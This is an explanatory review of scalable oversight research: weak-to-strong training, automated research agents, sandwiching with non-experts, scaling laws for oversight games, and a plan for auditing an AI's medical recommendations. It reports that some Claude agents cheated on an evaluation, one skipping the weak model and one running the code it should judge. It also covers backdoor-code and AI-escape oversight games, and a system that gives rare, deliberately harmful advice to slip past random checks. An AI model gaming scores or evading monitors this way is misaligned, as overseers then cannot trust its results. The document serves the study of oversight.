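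The large model can outdo its supervisor here because it has already learned a great deal from reading text. If it can write complicated code, it can probably also recognise whether code does what the user asked, and the supervisor's weak answers only have to show it which ability to use. But it may instead learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including the errors.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 sets of language questions, the large models typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40 per cent when the supervisor was nearly as strong as the student. They recovered only about 10 per cent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. This last task is the most relevant to oversight, because developers use such predictions as the reward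 when they train chatbots.

Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the student model's confidence in its own answers, even where the supervisor disagreed. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR on language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The change did not help on every task, and it relies on the student usually being right when the two disagree.

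When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on language questions, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that the supervisor's accuracy and calibration limit how well the student can do, and that the student should not train on the supervisor's answers for too long.

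Burns and colleagues give two reasons why overseeing superhuman models may be harder than their experiments suggest. Their large models were trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks well, but nobody has written superhuman answers to train a future model on. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what humans would say, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors.

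It is also unclear what happens as the gap in ability between supervisor and student grows. On the language questions, larger students recovered more of the performance gap (a higher PGR), but in an image-recognition test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily as the supervisor got weaker relative to the student.

### Nine copies of Claude work on the problem

In 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked whether AI could find better training methods. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods on a pair of small open models that had to pick the better of two chat answers. The researchers' best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

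One of the agents' methods assumes that the weak model is more reliable on some subjects than on others. It estimates how likely each of the weak model's answers is to be wrong, then combines that estimate with the strong model's own answer. This method had a PGR of 0.78.

According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but less well on coding, with a PGR of 0.47. The second-best method worked on mathematics but reduced performance on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could be due to chance.

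The 0.97 figure overstates how close the problem is to a solution. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against the correct answers, and no such server would exist for a system that outperforms everyone. The results on mathematics and coding are better evidence, because they test the methods on tasks other than the chat answers the agents used to develop them.

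Some of the agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the weak model. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but they could do so because they understood the tricks.

### Putting non-experts in charge

A small model may not behave much like a human overseer. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a test with people, now called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. For example, people with no medical training might try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook. Once they are satisfied, doctors check the advice. The doctors don't help produce it, so if the non-experts' method keeps yielding advice that passes, there is some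 reason to use the method where no expert exists.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used answer keys instead of experts. People chatted with a model about difficult exam questions, or about a roughly 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
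| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did clearly better than people alone or the model alone. But the table covers only eight people, after the researchers removed two who had done too well without help. The participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not. And they were overconfident. When the researchers pooled the participants' answers, the answers to 84 of the 100 exam questions had the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, but only 81 per cent of those answers were right.

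*Confirmation bias* suggests a less encouraging explanation for the gain. In a reanalysis of the data, people who chatted with the model for longer about an exam question were less likely to get it right. Participants may have succeeded mainly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's otherwise. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

The same paper reports two new experiments in which people had little such knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model's initial answer was right three times out of four. In the first experiment, the 192 participants answered correctly 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after questioning the model. They would have reached 75 per cent by always accepting its initial answer.

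In the second, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Those who also received the model's suggestions about what to look up were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for the rest. Neither group did better than it would have by simply accepting the model's answers. Researching the questions made people more confident in those answers, even when the answers were wrong.

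In a more hopeful result from the first experiment, people who had read arguments for both answers did better on the questions the model got wrong. However, this comparison was unplanned, and each person saw only one such question.

These models are old, but a newer model would be right more often and so would be harder to improve on. The results also fit Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which *Confirmation bias* cites. When the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends the design to people without software training who guide a model as it writes the requirements for a program.

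### How the capability gap affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They treat it as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and use Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win:

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400)).

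Equal players each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. But some games favour the overseer, so it can win against an opponent with greater general ability. Engels and colleagues therefore rated each model separately as overseer and as opponent, and studied how both ratings changed with its general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

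They also considered oversight in stages. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 80 per cent of the time all work only 51 per cent of the time. With the best number of steps, and a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chances of success were:

| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
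|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge two opposing models | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The judge may have had only two answers to choose from, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues on which the game is modelled. If so, guessing would succeed half the time, and the debate figure is less reassuring than it looks.

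How the ratings changed is more informative than the percentages. In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In the backdoor code task, extra ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, though mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better. A developer who can choose how to supervise a system should therefore look for a task in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen.

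The percentages are not forecasts for real systems. The programs were short, the escape was a story generated by another model, and the debaters could not secretly cooperate. An overseer who fails nine times in ten in a game may have safeguards outside the game, such as the power to switch the system off.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Sometimes no single expert knows the answer, but several experts each know part of it. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements.

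Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist. The tester picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in her field. If she says no, the tester checks whether the AI chose the answer she ruled out. When the AI is wrong, there is a one in K − 1 chance that she ruled out the answer it chose. If q is the share of questions on which the AI avoided the excluded answer, then

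accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible answers and q at 90 per cent, the AI's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 per cent, and nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate it.

To match the precision of a test with known answers, the tester needs 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy times as many questions, where K is the number of options per question. With four options and an accuracy of 80 per cent, that is 3.5 times as many. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 per cent, it is 71 times as many.

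The method is also sensitive to the specialists' mistakes. If an AI system with four options is right 90 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of the specialists' exclusions wrongly rule out the correct answer, its estimated accuracy falls to about 87 per cent, because the formula multiplies each apparent error by three. Specialists would therefore have to be much more reliable at ruling out illnesses than the AI is at diagnosing them.

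No specialists took part in the experiments; Yin and colleagues created the exclusions from answer keys. The accuracy estimated from these exclusions was roughly right on several tests. Automated searches for better ways to organise AI agents also worked when exclusions replaced the correct answers. The approach needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it suits diagnosis better than legal strategy.

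### Whether laboratories use these methods

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield wrote in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that there is "no documented case" of leading AI laboratories using such protocols in production. The research described here is consistent with that. The closest example, Anthropic's trial on Claude Sonnet 4, used production systems but was an experiment, and it did not produce a clear improvement. Google DeepMind's training with debate was also research.

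The claim depends on what counts as such a protocol. Yin and colleagues count training on feedback from other AI models as one, and Anthropic has publicly described training Claude partly this way. Laboratories may also use methods they have not published. The claim is therefore best read as limited to debate, sandwiching and weak-to-strong training, and to what the public can confirm.

Laboratories already have models check other models' work, mostly because there is so much of it. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They quote an OpenAI researcher who says staff have no choice but to have one copy of a model read what another has written. They think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

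One proposal is for independent auditors to pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. This is much like an oral examination of a doctoral thesis. It would show whether a laboratory's staff still understand their own work, but it would be hard to apply to work that no human can understand.

### How far the comparison with human experts holds

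The best argument for using the human evidence is that much of it concerns the overseer, who is still human. Jurors who become generally sceptical when experts disagree will not change because the advisor is a machine, and neither will doctors who are misled by bad advice even when it comes with an explanation. The freelancers who grew more confident in wrong answers were dealing with an AI system, and they behaved much as the research on experts would predict. The arithmetic of error rates and shared mistakes also applies to any advisor, human or machine.

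AI makes some tests practical that are impractical with people. To measure experts' bias towards the side that hired them, Murrie and colleagues had to deceive 108 professionals. A psychologist who scored the same file twice would remember it, but a model need not remember earlier runs. A tester can therefore give it the same file a thousand times and tell it in half of the runs that the prosecution is paying. The tester can also change one fact, such as the patient's age, to see whether the advice changes when it should.

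The best argument against comparing AI systems to doctors and lawyers is that a system more capable than every human expert has no human peers to catch its mistakes, so people may never learn whether some of its answers were right. Evidence that oversight works on questions people can eventually answer may be of little help in judging whether it works on the rest.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses letting AI systems take over safety research and strategic decisions. Such systems would need good judgment where feedback is poor or absent, and must not secretly work against the people who rely on them. The paper recommends handing over to systems only slightly above the minimum ability needed for the work, to keep the gap in ability between them and their overseers as small as possible. Competition between developers encourages them to use more capable systems.

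Another difference is that all copies of a model may make the same mistake at once, whereas doctors have their own habits and one doctor's misunderstanding affects only her own patients. Wen and colleagues saw something similar in their nine agents, which soon settled on a few similar ideas when they were not given separate starting points. But a developer who finds the mistake can correct every copy at once, which is impossible with doctors.

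AI systems' abilities are also less even. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading systems do very well on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks, and that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice.

Liability and reputation also work differently for AI systems. A doctor knows while giving advice that she could lose her licence, her income and her colleagues' respect if the advice is reckless. A model has no licence or savings to lose, but its developer can lose money and reputation, and so has a reason to test the model. That risk affects the model's advice only through training. Training can shape behaviour more directly than a fear of lawsuits, though it may teach a model to please its grader instead of the user.

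The human evidence seems more reliable when it shows oversight failing than when it shows oversight working. If doctors and judges are poor at spotting a human expert's errors, they are unlikely to be better at spotting those of a more capable AI system. But a safeguard that works on surgeons may not work on AI systems if it depends on surgeons having colleagues, careers to protect, and blind spots that differ from one surgeon to another.

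### A plan for 10,000 recommendations

Suppose a health service asks an AI system to recommend whether each of 10,000 patients should stop taking a certain drug. The system is better at this than the service's specialists, so they cannot correct it just by reading its reasons.

The service could mix in 300 cases whose answers it already knows, without marking them as tests. If the system makes no errors on them, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about 1 per cent, so up to about 100 of the 10,000 recommendations could still be wrong. A single error in the 300 cases would raise that number to about 160. With 3,000 hidden cases and no errors, the number would be about 10.

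These figures are valid only if the hidden cases resemble a random sample of the real ones and the system treats both in the same way. Old textbook cases would probably meet neither condition. It would be safer to choose 300 of the 10,000 patients at random and have a panel of specialists work out the answers without seeing the system's advice. The system could not recognise the test cases, because they would all be real patients. If 100 of the 10,000 recommendations were wrong, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, even if the errors all had the same cause.

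But the panel can be wrong too. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases and the system in 1 per cent, they will disagree in about nine of every 300 cases, and the panel will be at fault in about six of those. A service that always sided with its panel would blame the system for all nine, tripling its apparent error rate. The service has to settle each disagreement with new evidence, such as a blood test or what later happens to the patient. If the panel and the system make the same mistake, the service will count it as a success.

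Some patients may have conditions so unusual that the panel can't reach an answer. If there are 2,000 of them, a clean result on the other patients doesn't show how accurate the system is on these. If it were wrong about 10 per cent of them, that would mean 200 more errors. The service should report these patients separately and not assume that a good average for the others applies to them.

Errors may also be concentrated in one group. If 100 of the patients have a rare kidney disease, a random sample of 300 will include about three of them, and sometimes none. The system could be wrong about all 100 without anyone noticing. The service can protect this group by checking the recommendations for 60 of its members. If all 60 are right, probably no more than three of the other 40 are wrong.

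Checking a few hundred or even a few thousand patients is not much use against a system that gives deliberately bad advice only rarely. If it gave one deliberately harmful recommendation among 10,000 patients, checking 300 of them at random would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it, and checking 3,000 would have a 30 per cent chance.

Once the service knows roughly how often the system is wrong, it can look for the errors that remain. Suppose there are 100 errors, and a second model checks every recommendation. The second model is also wrong 1 per cent of the time, and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's. The two models will disagree on roughly 99 patients, and the first model will be wrong in half of those cases. They will make the same mistake on roughly 50 other patients, and nobody will review those cases because the models agree.

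A human reviewer then decides the 99 disagreements after reading each model's argument. How much this helps depends on how often she picks the right side:

| Reviewer picks the right side | Errors left, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always | 50 |
| 85% of the time | 65 |
| 58% of the time | 92 |
| 50% of the time | 100 |

The figures of 85 and 58 per cent are roughly what people achieved in AI debates with and without genuine quotations. The health service should therefore let the models quote from the patient's records and use software to check the quotations. The reviewer may still do worse than 85 per cent, because the models will tend to disagree about the hardest cases. For these 99 patients, another medical test will probably help more than another round of argument.

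Patients' own doctors could also override the system. But if the system is right 99 per cent of the time and a doctor 75 per cent, doctors who followed their own view in 500 disagreements would correct about 15 errors and introduce about 485. An override makes more sense when the doctor knows something the records don't show, for example that the patient stopped taking the drug a month ago. The service could ask doctors to enter the missing fact and run the system again before overriding it. If the advice changes, the doctor has corrected an error. If it doesn't, she has learned that the fact may matter less than she thought.
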